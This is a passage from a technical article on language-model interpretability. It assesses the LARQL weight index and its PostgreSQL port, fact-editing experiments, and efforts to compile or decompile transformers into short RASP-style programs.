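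The comparison with a database works less well for a whole layer, because the layer adds up the writing vectors of all its active features. A typical text activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's features. In at least 68 per cent of examples, the layer's top token was not the top token of any single feature. For example, if one feature adds 3 to "cat" and 2 to "dog", and another adds 3 to "fox" and 2 to "dog", then "dog" has the highest total, 4. A search for features whose top token is "dog" would miss both.

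### Building the index

Hay's main example is Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. Like Llama, Gemma uses gated feed-forward layers, in which each feature has two reading vectors, `gate` and `up`, and a writing vector, `down`:

```
output = sum over features i of
         curve( gate(i) · x ) × ( up(i) · x ) × down(i)
```

Here *x* is the token's normalised vector. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) treats everything before the writing vector as the feature's activation, so the layer's output is still a sum of values weighted by how well their keys match.

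LARQL copies the gate vectors into one file and the embedding table into another, and summarises what each feature writes in a third. Gemma has 10,240 features per layer, or 348,160 in total. These features are the model's hidden units, so LARQL needs to label them but not discover them. The smallest index takes up about 3 GB and supports only searches. A 6 GB version can also run the model, and a 10 GB version can turn an edited index back into an ordinary model file.

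To present a feature as a fact, LARQL needs an entity, a relation and a target. The gate vector can supply the entity, "France", if the embedding of that word matches it well, and the writing vector can supply the target, "Paris", but neither supplies the relation's name, "capital".

LARQL gets its relations from clustering, which groups similar features, and from probes, which test features against known relations. It lists 512 relation types for Gemma. Because 512 is a power of two, Hay probably set the number of clusters in advance. The weights may connect France with Paris, but the name for that connection comes from somebody outside the model. The probe labels are in a separate file, and users can download a different set for the same weights.

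A search then looks for the gate vectors with the largest dot products with a query vector, which LARQL calls a nearest-neighbour search. The small index leaves out the `up` vectors, so the search can't tell how strongly a feature would act, or in which direction. Suppose three features all favour "Paris" and have the same gate score:

| gate score | up score | activation | effect on "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|
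| 4 | 2 | 8 | large increase |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | hardly any |
| 4 | −1 | −4 | decrease |

The search would rank all three equally.

### What LARQL returns for France

The command `DESCRIBE "France"` gives four results from layers 14 to 27, all with labels from probes:

| relation | target | score | layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| capital | Paris | 1436.9 | 27 |
| language | French | 35.2 | 24 |
| continent | Europe | 14.4 | 25 |
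| borders | Spain | 13.3 | 18 |

The facts are correct, but the command gets them without running the model. LARQL compares only the embedding of "France" with the gate vectors in layer 27. In a forward pass, layers 0 to 26 would have added to that vector first. Geva and colleagues make a similar assumption in their own method, that all layers use the same vector space as the output, and they call it naive.

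`WALK` searches the layers for features that match a prompt, again without attention, so nothing passes from one token to another. "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Spain is" both end in the token " is", so a search from that token's embedding would return the same features for both. A search from "France" would distinguish the countries but leave out the word "capital". `WALK` can therefore suggest features worth examining, but it cannot reproduce the model's prediction.

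`INFER` does run the full model, using ordinary matrix code for attention, and gives "Paris" a probability of 97.91 per cent. `TRACE` runs it too and splits the score for "Paris" into what attention and the feed-forward step add in each layer:

| layer | rank of "Paris" | probability | from attention | from feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 50 | 0.002 | +22.2 | +34.4 |
| 23 | 10 | 0.024 | −16.9 | +55.9 |
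| 24 | 1 | 0.714 | +105.7 | +24.4 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.997 | +4.3 | +94.4 |
| 26 | 1 | 0.999 | +83.1 | +18.7 |

This table is hard to reconcile with the slogan. In layer 24, where "Paris" moves into first place, attention adds more than four times as much as the feed-forward step. Over the five layers, attention supplies 198.4 of the total 426.2, or 47 per cent. "Paris" already has a probability of 99.9 per cent after layer 26, so the layer 27 feature that tops the `DESCRIBE` results comes too late to explain the answer to this prompt.

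The facts may still come from feed-forward layers. An earlier layer could have added information about Paris to the vector for "France", which attention then copied to the last token. Like any method that splits the final score, `TRACE` would attribute that whole contribution to attention. Even so, the model needs attention to retrieve the answer, and the smallest LARQL index leaves attention out.

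### An index that reads every row

LARQL's documentation gives 0.008 milliseconds for searching one layer and 0.3 for all 34. These times cannot refer to the full Gemma index. One layer's gate vectors take up about 105 MB at 32 bits per number, and reading them in 0.008 milliseconds would require 13,000 GB per second, about four times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's H100. Elsewhere, the documentation gives 2.78 milliseconds per layer for an index of Gemma's size, or 95 for all 34 layers, which is plausible on a laptop. The shorter times probably come from a small test index.

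A normal database index saves time by skipping most rows, but LARQL computes the dot product with every gate vector in a layer, just as the model does. It therefore saves little time when running the full model. On the same processor, `INFER` takes 517 milliseconds with the index and 535 with ordinary matrix code. `DESCRIBE` is much faster, at 33 milliseconds, because it leaves out most of the model's computation.

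### Mixed features, probes and rounding

A table of facts works best if each feature has one meaning, but many features have several. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues describe a hidden unit in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. LARQL can list other tokens next to a feature's main target, but a single label such as "capital" would still leave out most of what such a unit does.

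Researchers often train sparse autoencoders to separate such mixtures. Ye and colleagues compared the resulting features with the original ones in several models and found them only slightly easier to interpret. This supports Hay's decision to index the hidden units directly, since they are already part of the model and take no work to find.

But a few features explain little of a layer's output. Ye and colleagues found that only keeping the 10 most active features for each token explained 16 per cent of the variation in the output of a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and 24 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. Hay's example of `WALK` also retrieves the top 10. Even if the search found the right ones, they might account for only a small part of what the layer adds.

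Ye and colleagues' results also show that a successful probe is weak evidence that training stored something in a feature. They trained simple classifiers on a model's features to predict properties of a text, such as its sentiment. The classifiers scored 0.827 in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, but they also scored 0.798 on a model with random weights. LARQL's probes may be more demanding because they test relations between entities, but the documentation reports no comparison with random weights.

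Hay also warns that `DESCRIBE` and `WALK` give noisy results on GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI's open-weight mixture-of-experts model, whose weights are rounded to 4 bits. He recommends `INFER` for accurate answers. `INFER` uses the same rounded weights, so the knowledge must survive the rounding. Small errors probably partly cancel when the model adds up many features, whereas a search examines each feature separately. If so, some of the model's knowledge exists only in the combination of features.

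### Inserting a fact

LARQL can also change a model. Hay's main demonstration adds an invented fact:

```sql
INSERT INTO EDGES (entity, relation, target)
VALUES ("Atlantis", "capital-of", "Poseidon");
```

The program records the change in a patch and leaves the original files alone, so a user can remove the patch later. One fact takes about 10 KB, roughly the size of a vector of 2,560 32-bit numbers. `COMPILE` then writes the change into the weights, and other software can run the edited model.

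In SQL, `INSERT` adds a row and leaves the others unchanged. A transformer layer has a fixed number of features, so LARQL replaces the writing vectors of existing features, usually in several layers. Those features may already have a use. Ye and colleagues studied a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and found that 99.9 per cent of its features became active at least once.

After the edit, Gemma completes "The capital of Atlantis is" with "Pose", the first token of "Poseidon", with a probability of 56.91 per cent. "Paris" is still the most likely completion for France, at 67.34 per cent, and Hay describes this related fact as preserved. But in his ordinary example, the same France prompt gave "Paris" 97.91 per cent. If the runs are comparable, adding one invented fact about Atlantis lowered the probability of "Paris" by about 31 percentage points. Hay gives no figure from just before this edit, so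 a difference in settings could explain some of the drop.

Even a clean edit would not show where the model stores a fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng, Bau and colleagues searched for facts by adding random noise to the subject of a sentence, restoring the original values at one layer, and checking whether the right answer came back. They then edited a layer in the range this test identified. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues also tried editing other layers. The test results were almost useless for predicting the best layer to edit, and many edits worked in layers where the test had found little sign of the fact.

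This makes sense in a model whose layers all add to the same residual stream, because a strong enough addition can change the answer wherever it enters, unless later layers cancel it. The Atlantis edit shows that changing certain writing vectors can make "Pose" likely after one prompt, but not that Gemma stores the capitals of real countries in those features.

Recent studies of other editing methods have also found that short tests exaggerate success. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edits could correct a model's wrong answers to questions and found a success rate of 38.5 per cent, compared with about 96 per cent in earlier evaluations. Many of those evaluations gave the model the correct earlier tokens as it produced each answer, so one mistake could not lead to others. Hay's result for "Pose" covers only the first token.

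The methods failed badly by the time Yang and colleagues had made 1,000 edits one after another. Hay estimates that a patch with 1,000 facts would take up 10 MB, but the retrieval test in his documentation inserts ten facts, and the model recalls all of them.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that leading methods fail on simple negations. A model that has only learned to write "Poseidon" whenever Atlantis comes up would also write it when asked which city is not the capital of Atlantis. Nobody seems to have tested LARQL this way, and its method may do better or worse than the ones in these studies.

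Someone who only wants correct answers about Atlantis may not need to edit the weights. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Cohen, Biran and colleagues checked whether related facts changed consistently after an edit. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better than the weight edits they tested. An ordinary database table can store such facts, and deleting one doesn't change the model's answers about France.

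### A weight index inside PostgreSQL

Greg Burd's extension pg_infer brings LARQL's index to PostgreSQL 18. Burd credits Hay's project with the file format, the search method and the labelling. His version stores the index in PostgreSQL's own pages, so the database's backups and copies include the model. This query looks up the capital of France:

```sql
SELECT target, layer
FROM describe('France')
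WHERE relation = 'capital';
```

For Qwen 0.5B, a much smaller model than Gemma, "Paris" scores 42.7 at layer 18, while "French" scores 38.1 and "Europe" 35.4. Another of Burd's queries keeps only results that score above 30. The same limit would remove "Europe" from LARQL's results for Gemma, where it scores 14.4, so users need to choose a new limit for each model.

The extension can also sort documents by how closely the model relates their titles to a phrase. In Burd's example, a search for "neural architecture search" finds "AutoML for Deep Networks", although the two share no words. Ordinary embedding searches can also find such matches, and the announcement does not compare the two methods' accuracy.

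Burd suggests that a company could restore an old backup to see what its model output about a topic at a given time. The `describe` function would only partly show this, because it searches the weights without running the model. It would return the associations in the old index, which may differ from the answers users received.

Nearly all of pg_infer's code is in Rust, a general-purpose programming language. Unlike the PostgreSQL version of GPT-2, pg_infer does not translate the model's arithmetic into joins and sums.

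In an announcement of 22 May 2026, Burd describes version 1.0.0 as "not a beta and not a research toy" and its file format as stable. kermatt's post *PostgreSQL ext makes LLM available as an index for similarity searches,inference* (2026) reproduces the project's introduction from nine days earlier, which labels version 0.1.0 experimental and says that the file format may change and that nobody was using the extension in production. The introduction also mentions more than 769 passing tests.

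Both descriptions could be accurate because they refer to different versions, but nine days is a short time for software to mature. The version number is also weak evidence of maturity, since PostgreSQL's *News Archive* (2026) shows that Burd announced another extension on the same day whose first public release was version 1.3.0. The pg_infer announcement warns that there are certainly undiscovered bugs and advises caution.

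### Checks by Hay and others

Hay has tested LARQL's forward pass more thoroughly than the developers of the SQL versions appear to have tested theirs. His program compares LARQL with PyTorch and another standard implementation by measuring how well each predicts the same text. In May 2026, the comparison revealed three errors in how LARQL loaded model settings, including a normalisation constant and scaling factors for the rotations that encode word order. After he fixed them, LARQL's results for four model families, including Gemma 3 and Llama 3, matched PyTorch's to within 0.01 per cent.

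Divinci AI's *LARQL*, a modified copy of the project, includes an older version of the documentation that lacks this test but has the same France and Atlantis figures. Hay therefore probably produced the figures before fixing the errors, and the exact percentages may be slightly different now. The test also covers only the full model, so it cannot show whether `DESCRIBE` returns the right facts or whether their labels are correct.

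Divinci AI has published its own indexes for models from several companies, which suggests the extraction works beyond Hay's examples. The company sells commercial licences for these indexes, so it is not a neutral evaluator. Its measurements of "layer temperature", which it calls a universal constant, vary between models, from 0.012 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.804 for Qwen3 8B in its own table, even without a model it marks as an anomaly. Three runs on one Gemma model agreed to within about 1 per cent.

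Divinci AI reports that edits fail in models with 1-bit weights, and that the internal structure it sees in other models breaks down there. This may be its most useful finding. One of its two examples belongs to Microsoft's BitNet family, which Burd recommends for pg_infer because it runs well on database servers without GPUs. The models that are cheapest to run in a database may therefore be among the hardest to search or edit this way, although Divinci AI had not yet published its papers on this.

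No independent evaluation of LARQL seems to exist. A basic one could compare the results of `DESCRIBE` with the model's answers to ordinary questions on a thousand known facts. For the facts on which they agree, the evaluator could then switch off the listed features and, separately, an equal number of random ones. If the answers changed only when the listed features were off, the index would have captured part of the mechanism that produces them and not just words that go together.

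## Attempts to replace the arithmetic with a shorter program

A short SQL query can find the most frequent letter in a text by counting the letters and keeping the top row. A transformer trained on the same task may use millions of weights. An exact translation would keep them all, and an index like LARQL's would only rearrange them. Several research groups have instead asked whether such a transformer has learned something as simple as the query, and whether they can extract it.

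### A programming language for attention

In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes it as a way to reason about transformers through symbolic programs instead of network details. A RASP program starts with the tokens of a text and their positions, counted from 0. Its `select` operation marks the pairs of positions that meet a condition, and `aggregate` averages a value over the positions marked for each token. This program reverses a text:

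```
opposite = select(indices, length - 1 - indices, ==)
reverse  = aggregate(opposite, tokens)
```

For the three letters of "cat", it works like this:

| position | selects position | receives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | t |
| 1 | 1 | a |
| 2 | 0 | c |

The condition in `select` is a join condition, and `aggregate` is a grouped average. Each group has only one row here, so the SQL version needs no average:

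```sql
SELECT q.i, k.token
FROM text q
JOIN text k ON k.i = 3 - 1 - q.i;
```

Unlike softmax, `select` either includes a position or leaves it out. The example also needs a transformer without a causal mask, because the first letter of the result comes from the end of the text.

Weiss and colleagues compared the attention patterns in their programs with those of transformers trained on the same tasks. The similarity varied, and *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* (2024) reports that the patterns for reversing a text only partly matched. A trained transformer may therefore solve a task without following the program a person would write.

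### Compiling programs into weights

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, turns RASP programs into transformers. It encodes each `select` condition in attention weights and builds lookup tables for functions with a limited number of inputs. According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), the compiled models use hard attention and often have more layers than they need because the compiler assigns operations to layers by a rule of thumb. Researchers have also built test collections for such work, one with 121 programs generated by GPT-4 and another with 86 programs and their compiled transformers.

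*ALTA* (A Language for Transformer Analysis) presents a similar language. Its interpreter runs a program symbolically, and its compiler turns the program into transformer weights. Researchers can use tools like these to build transformers that implement a known algorithm, then check whether an interpretability method finds it.

The company Percepta took compilation much further, announcing in its *Field Notes* in March 2026 that its team had built a computer inside a transformer that runs arbitrary C programs for millions of steps. Tzamos (2026) explains in *Can LLMs Be Computers?* that the motive was a gap in language models' abilities, since they can solve research-level mathematics but struggle to multiply two numbers or complete a small Sudoku without outside tools.

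Before Percepta, *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* described how to set the weights of a few layers so that, run in a loop, they emulate a simple computer with a program counter and conditional branches. Percepta's main addition is speed. A program needs to fetch values from memory, and ordinary attention does this by comparing each query with every earlier token, so each step takes longer than the one before.

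austegard.com, in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, describes the shortcut. Percepta restricts each attention head to vectors of two numbers and places the keys for memory addresses on a parabola. One way to do this gives address *j* the key (2j, −j²) and a request for address *i* the query (i, 1):

```
query(i) · key(j) = 2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²
```

The score is highest when *j* equals *i*. If the request is for address 3, addresses 1 to 5 score 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. The scores rise to a single peak and then fall, which lets a search halve the range at each step, so searching a million addresses takes about 20 comparisons. The search finds only the best match, so it cannot replace an ordinary head that blends many tokens.

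The austegard.com post tries to validate Percepta's claim, and its title answers yes to Tzamos's question. If the claim holds, it shows what a transformer can do when someone chooses its weights, but it gives no information about the algorithms in GPT-2 or Gemma, whose weights came from training on text.

### Why compiled networks are easier to read

A compiler gives every variable its own place, so a reader who knows the compiler's conventions can recover the program from the weights. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) describes an attempt to automate this. A script assembled random RASP programs from five functions, choosing each function about as often as it appears in handwritten programs. Tracr compiled the programs, and the pairs of code and weights were used to train a model to turn weights back into code. Even a perfect decompiler trained this way might only have learned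 how Tracr arranges weights.

A recent experiment illustrates the difference between designed and trained weights. In November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could write the weights of small neural networks directly, without running any code. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated this in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* and compared Astra's network for the video game Breakout with one trained in the usual way. These were feedforward networks with 20,486 weights, not transformers.

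| | written by Astra | trained |
|---|---|---|
| share of weights in use | 4% | nearly all |
| median size of those weights | 10 | 0.08 |
| largest weight | 1,000 | below 9 |

Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then each translated the written network into Python. They could analyse the weights but had instructions not to run it. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The network's strategy is to work out which way the ball is moving, predict the column where it will land, and move the paddle there, regardless of the bricks.

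This is a perfect match between a neural network and a readable program, but Astra had designed the network around a program. Much less could be read from trained networks. Goworek and colleagues trained a network to play Whac-A-Mole and showed Astra its weights three times. Astra found the nine holes and named the game every time, but it incorrectly inferred that the player collected moles by stepping on them. The player has to stand on a mole and choose the action that normally does nothing.

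### Training a transformer that converts to code

One way to avoid this problem is to train a model that already has the form of a program, as Friedman, Wettig and Chen did in 2023 with Transformer Programs. They restricted the model to hard attention and to variables with a fixed set of possible values, then trained it with gradients as usual. The restrictions guarantee that every trained model can be converted to code, but the code may be long and may not solve the task.

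*Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) builds on that design with the Discrete Transformer. Its residual stream is a list of separate numbers, and each step appends its result to the list instead of adding it to the existing numbers. Each attention head copies one number from one position, and each feed-forward block is tiny and usually reads only two numbers. Training gradually lowers a temperature setting until each possible input is either fully selected or ignored.

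The extraction program tests whether each attention head always reads from a fixed distance back or picks the largest or smallest value in a recent window. For each feed-forward block, it records inputs and outputs and searches for a formula that fits them. It then starts at the output and replaces every variable with its definition until the only variables left are the input tokens.

One of the tasks is to decide whether the last two bits of a sequence differ. A head can fetch the previous bit *b*, and a block can combine it with the current bit *a*:

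```
result = a + b − 2ab
```

The XOR of two bits is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Zhang and colleagues report that their method does about as well as an earlier one for recurrent networks on the tasks both can handle, and that it also handles tasks with continuous values. Some heads fit neither pattern, but they had no effect on the final programs.

The method works because the design prevents the mixing that makes GPT-2 hard to read. Each number in the residual stream has one source and never changes. The experiments cover algorithmic tasks, so they don't show how much such a strict design would reduce the performance of a model trained on language.

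### Decompiling ordinary transformers

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with GPT-2's architecture in the normal way, each on a single task. They trained the models on texts of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on texts of up to 150. Their version of RASP uses softmax, so it can express the models' attention exactly.

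The first step translates the model into a longer program. The residual stream adds everything into one vector, but the translation keeps a separate variable for every route information can take, such as from a token through a head in layer 1 and then a head in layer 2. This lets each variable stay in readable units, with one entry for each possible token or position. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold with each added layer. A one-layer model becomes a program of 56 lines, and a four-layer model becomes one of 16,201,616 lines. The formula for these line counts gives about 6 × 10³² lines for GPT-2 small.

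The translation also requires normalisation to divide by a constant instead of the vector's own standard deviation. The experiments tested whether each model still worked with this change.

The next step is pruning, which is done in stages so that the full program never has to be written out. Each connection gets a gate set somewhere between open and closed. Training pushes the gates shut while keeping the output close to the original model's, and a constant replaces whatever a closed gate blocks. The last step replaces the remaining matrices, where possible, with ready-made operations such as "the same token" or "one position earlier".

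Huang and colleagues count a program as successful if it matches the model's predictions on at least 90 per cent of test texts. A text counts as a match only if the two agree at every position that matters for the task. They keep the shortest program that passes.

For the most frequent token in a text, both the one-layer and the four-layer model shrank to three lines. In outline:

```
shares     = average of the one-hot token vectors in the text
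scores     = shares
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

A one-hot vector has a 1 in the column for its token and 0 elsewhere, so averaging the vectors gives each token's share of the text. For "banana", the shares are 3/6 for a, 2/6 for n and 1/6 for b. The letter a therefore gets the highest score, matching the result of a SQL query that counts letters.

The program for copying a text without repeated tokens is more interesting. Its first attention step stores the previous token next to each token. For the text 14, 23, 6, 9, this gives:

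| token | previous token |
|---|---|
| 14 | start marker |
| 23 | 14 |
| 6 | 23 |
| 9 | 6 |

After writing 23, the program finds the row whose previous token is 23 and writes that row's token, 6. This is an induction head, the one-line rule that Jurafsky and Martin describe for language models. Researchers had already suggested that transformers copy text this way, but here the pipeline found the rule without a person proposing it.

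A model trained to sort numbers also used a simple rule. At each step, it attended to the numbers larger than the last one it wrote, put most weight on the smallest of them, and wrote that number next.

### Where decompilation fails

The method succeeded on some model for 8 of the 11 algorithmic tasks. Whether it worked depended much more on how a model behaved with long texts than on its size:

| task | layers | heads | vector length | correct at 101–150 tokens | program found |
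|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| most frequent token | 4 | 4 | 256 | 99.7% | yes |
| copy, no repeats | 2 | 1 | 64 | 99.1% | yes |
| copy, no repeats | 4 | 4 | 256 | 0.0% | no |
| copy, with repeats | 4 | 4 | 256 | 0.0% | no |
| even or odd number of 1s | 4 | 4 | 256 | 63.2% | no |
| binary addition | 4 | 2 | 64 | 0.0% | no |

The larger of the two models that copy without repeats was always right on texts of the length it had trained on, but it failed on longer ones. This suggests that it had learned something other than the general rule, even though a short program for the task exists.

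Huang and colleagues regard such cases as findings about the models, not failures of their method, because a model that has not learned a general rule has no short program to extract. They also tested six models that were nearly perfect on short texts but poor on long ones, and required a match only on texts of up to 50 tokens. Three of the models became decompilable, while the match for the other three stayed close to zero.

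In a second set of experiments, the models had to recognise strings that follow a simple pattern. On 14 of the 17 patterns, the best model also handled long strings, but the method extracted programs for only 9 of those 14. One of the five failures was "abab" repeated any number of times. A person can state this rule in a few words, and a model with one layer and one head was right on every test string, but the method found no program. In all five cases, a constant could not replace normalisation. Another method might find short programs in these models.

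The result can also depend on the random starting point of training. When the researchers trained ten models from different starting points on the task of finding the most frequent token, the method produced the same program for all ten. On copying texts in which only pairs of neighbouring tokens had to be unique, all ten models handled long texts, but the method succeeded on only seven and produced four different programs. A task can therefore have several short programs, and a researcher can't tell from the task alone which one a particular model uses.

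The largest trained transformer that any of these studies reports matching with a short program has four layers, four heads and vectors of 256 numbers. Its layers contain about 3 million weights, compared with 85 million in those of GPT-2 small. It also performs one narrow task, while GPT-2 continues any English text.

### What a short program can hide

Counting lines can make a program look simpler than it is, because a single line may contain a large matrix. The sorting task has 150 possible numbers, and the line that selects the next one uses a table with a weight for every pair of numbers, more than 22,500 weights. A person can still read this table when it is shown as a picture, because the weights follow a regular pattern. But the ready-made operations replaced only 34 per cent of the `select` steps in the published programs and 19 per cent of the feed-forward steps. A person has to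 inspect the numbers in the remaining steps and propose a meaning for them.

These tables would be enormous for a language model. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a table with a weight for every pair would have 2.5 billion entries, about 20 times as many numbers as the whole model. GPT-2 avoids such tables by representing each token as a vector of only 768 numbers, which also makes its calculations hard to read.

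Pruning harder gives a shorter program that agrees with the model less often. Huang and colleagues pruned at several strengths to measure this trade-off, and used the 90 per cent threshold to decide where to stop. Across the models they decompiled, the final programs agreed with the originals on 95 per cent of texts on average. This is strong evidence that the programs capture the main algorithm, but the remaining 5 per cent could include the unusual inputs that matter most to an auditor.

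### Training with fewer weights

OpenAI has tried a less drastic restriction than the Discrete Transformer's. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. The researchers searched for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could still perform a given task. On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

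Here too, the researchers could make a circuit as accurate as they liked, but only by keeping more connections, which made it longer. When they removed a circuit's units and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

Turning a circuit into a program requires working out what each connection does. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a method that looks for an explanation of each weight separately. The method found explanations for a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models, including a model trained on computer code. It had far less success with ordinary models such as Pythia-70m, a small language model with 70 million weights.

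Sparsity makes the model less capable. OpenAI's Leo Gao estimated that the sparse model was at most as capable as GPT-1, the company's 2018 model, although nobody had compared them directly (reported in t3n's *OpenAI öffnet die Black Box*). OpenAI also trained "bridges", which convert between the internal vectors of a sparse model and those of an existing ordinary one. If the bridges work well enough, a researcher could study a behaviour in the sparse model and test the explanation in the ordinary one.

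### Could a language model become a short program?

Training choices matter so much that there is reason for optimism. Two transformers of similar size can solve the same task even if only one contains a short program. Developers could favour the readable kind by restricting attention, removing normalisation or forcing weights to zero. Parts of existing language models may also be translatable. Their induction heads do the same job as the extracted copying program, so a short rule might replace some heads while the other weights stay as they are. Huang and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

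They doubt that a whole language model could become a simple RASP program, because its training text covers so much, including grammar and world knowledge. Counting and copying compress well because one procedure covers every case, but facts compress poorly. No rule derives "Paris" from "France", so any program that completes sentences about capitals has to store that pair and many others.

Skills without clear rules may resist compression too. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without giving it any images. They compared the result with a network of the same design trained on 60,000 images, and with a simple method that averages the images of each digit and picks the closest average:

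| classifier | numbers stored | accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| written by Astra | up to 26,506 | 49.6% |
| average image of each digit | 7,840 | 82.0% |
| trained network | 26,506 | 96.7% |

Astra's design looks for strokes, loops and bars, as a person might when explaining what a 9 looks like, but it recognised at most 23 per cent of the 9s. The averages are easy to understand and take up less than a third of the space, but they get 18 per cent of the digits wrong, compared with about 3 per cent for the trained network. A small handwritten network is weak evidence about language models, and a better program for digits may exist. But predicting the next word in arbitrary text is probably more like recognising a scribbled 9 than counting letters.
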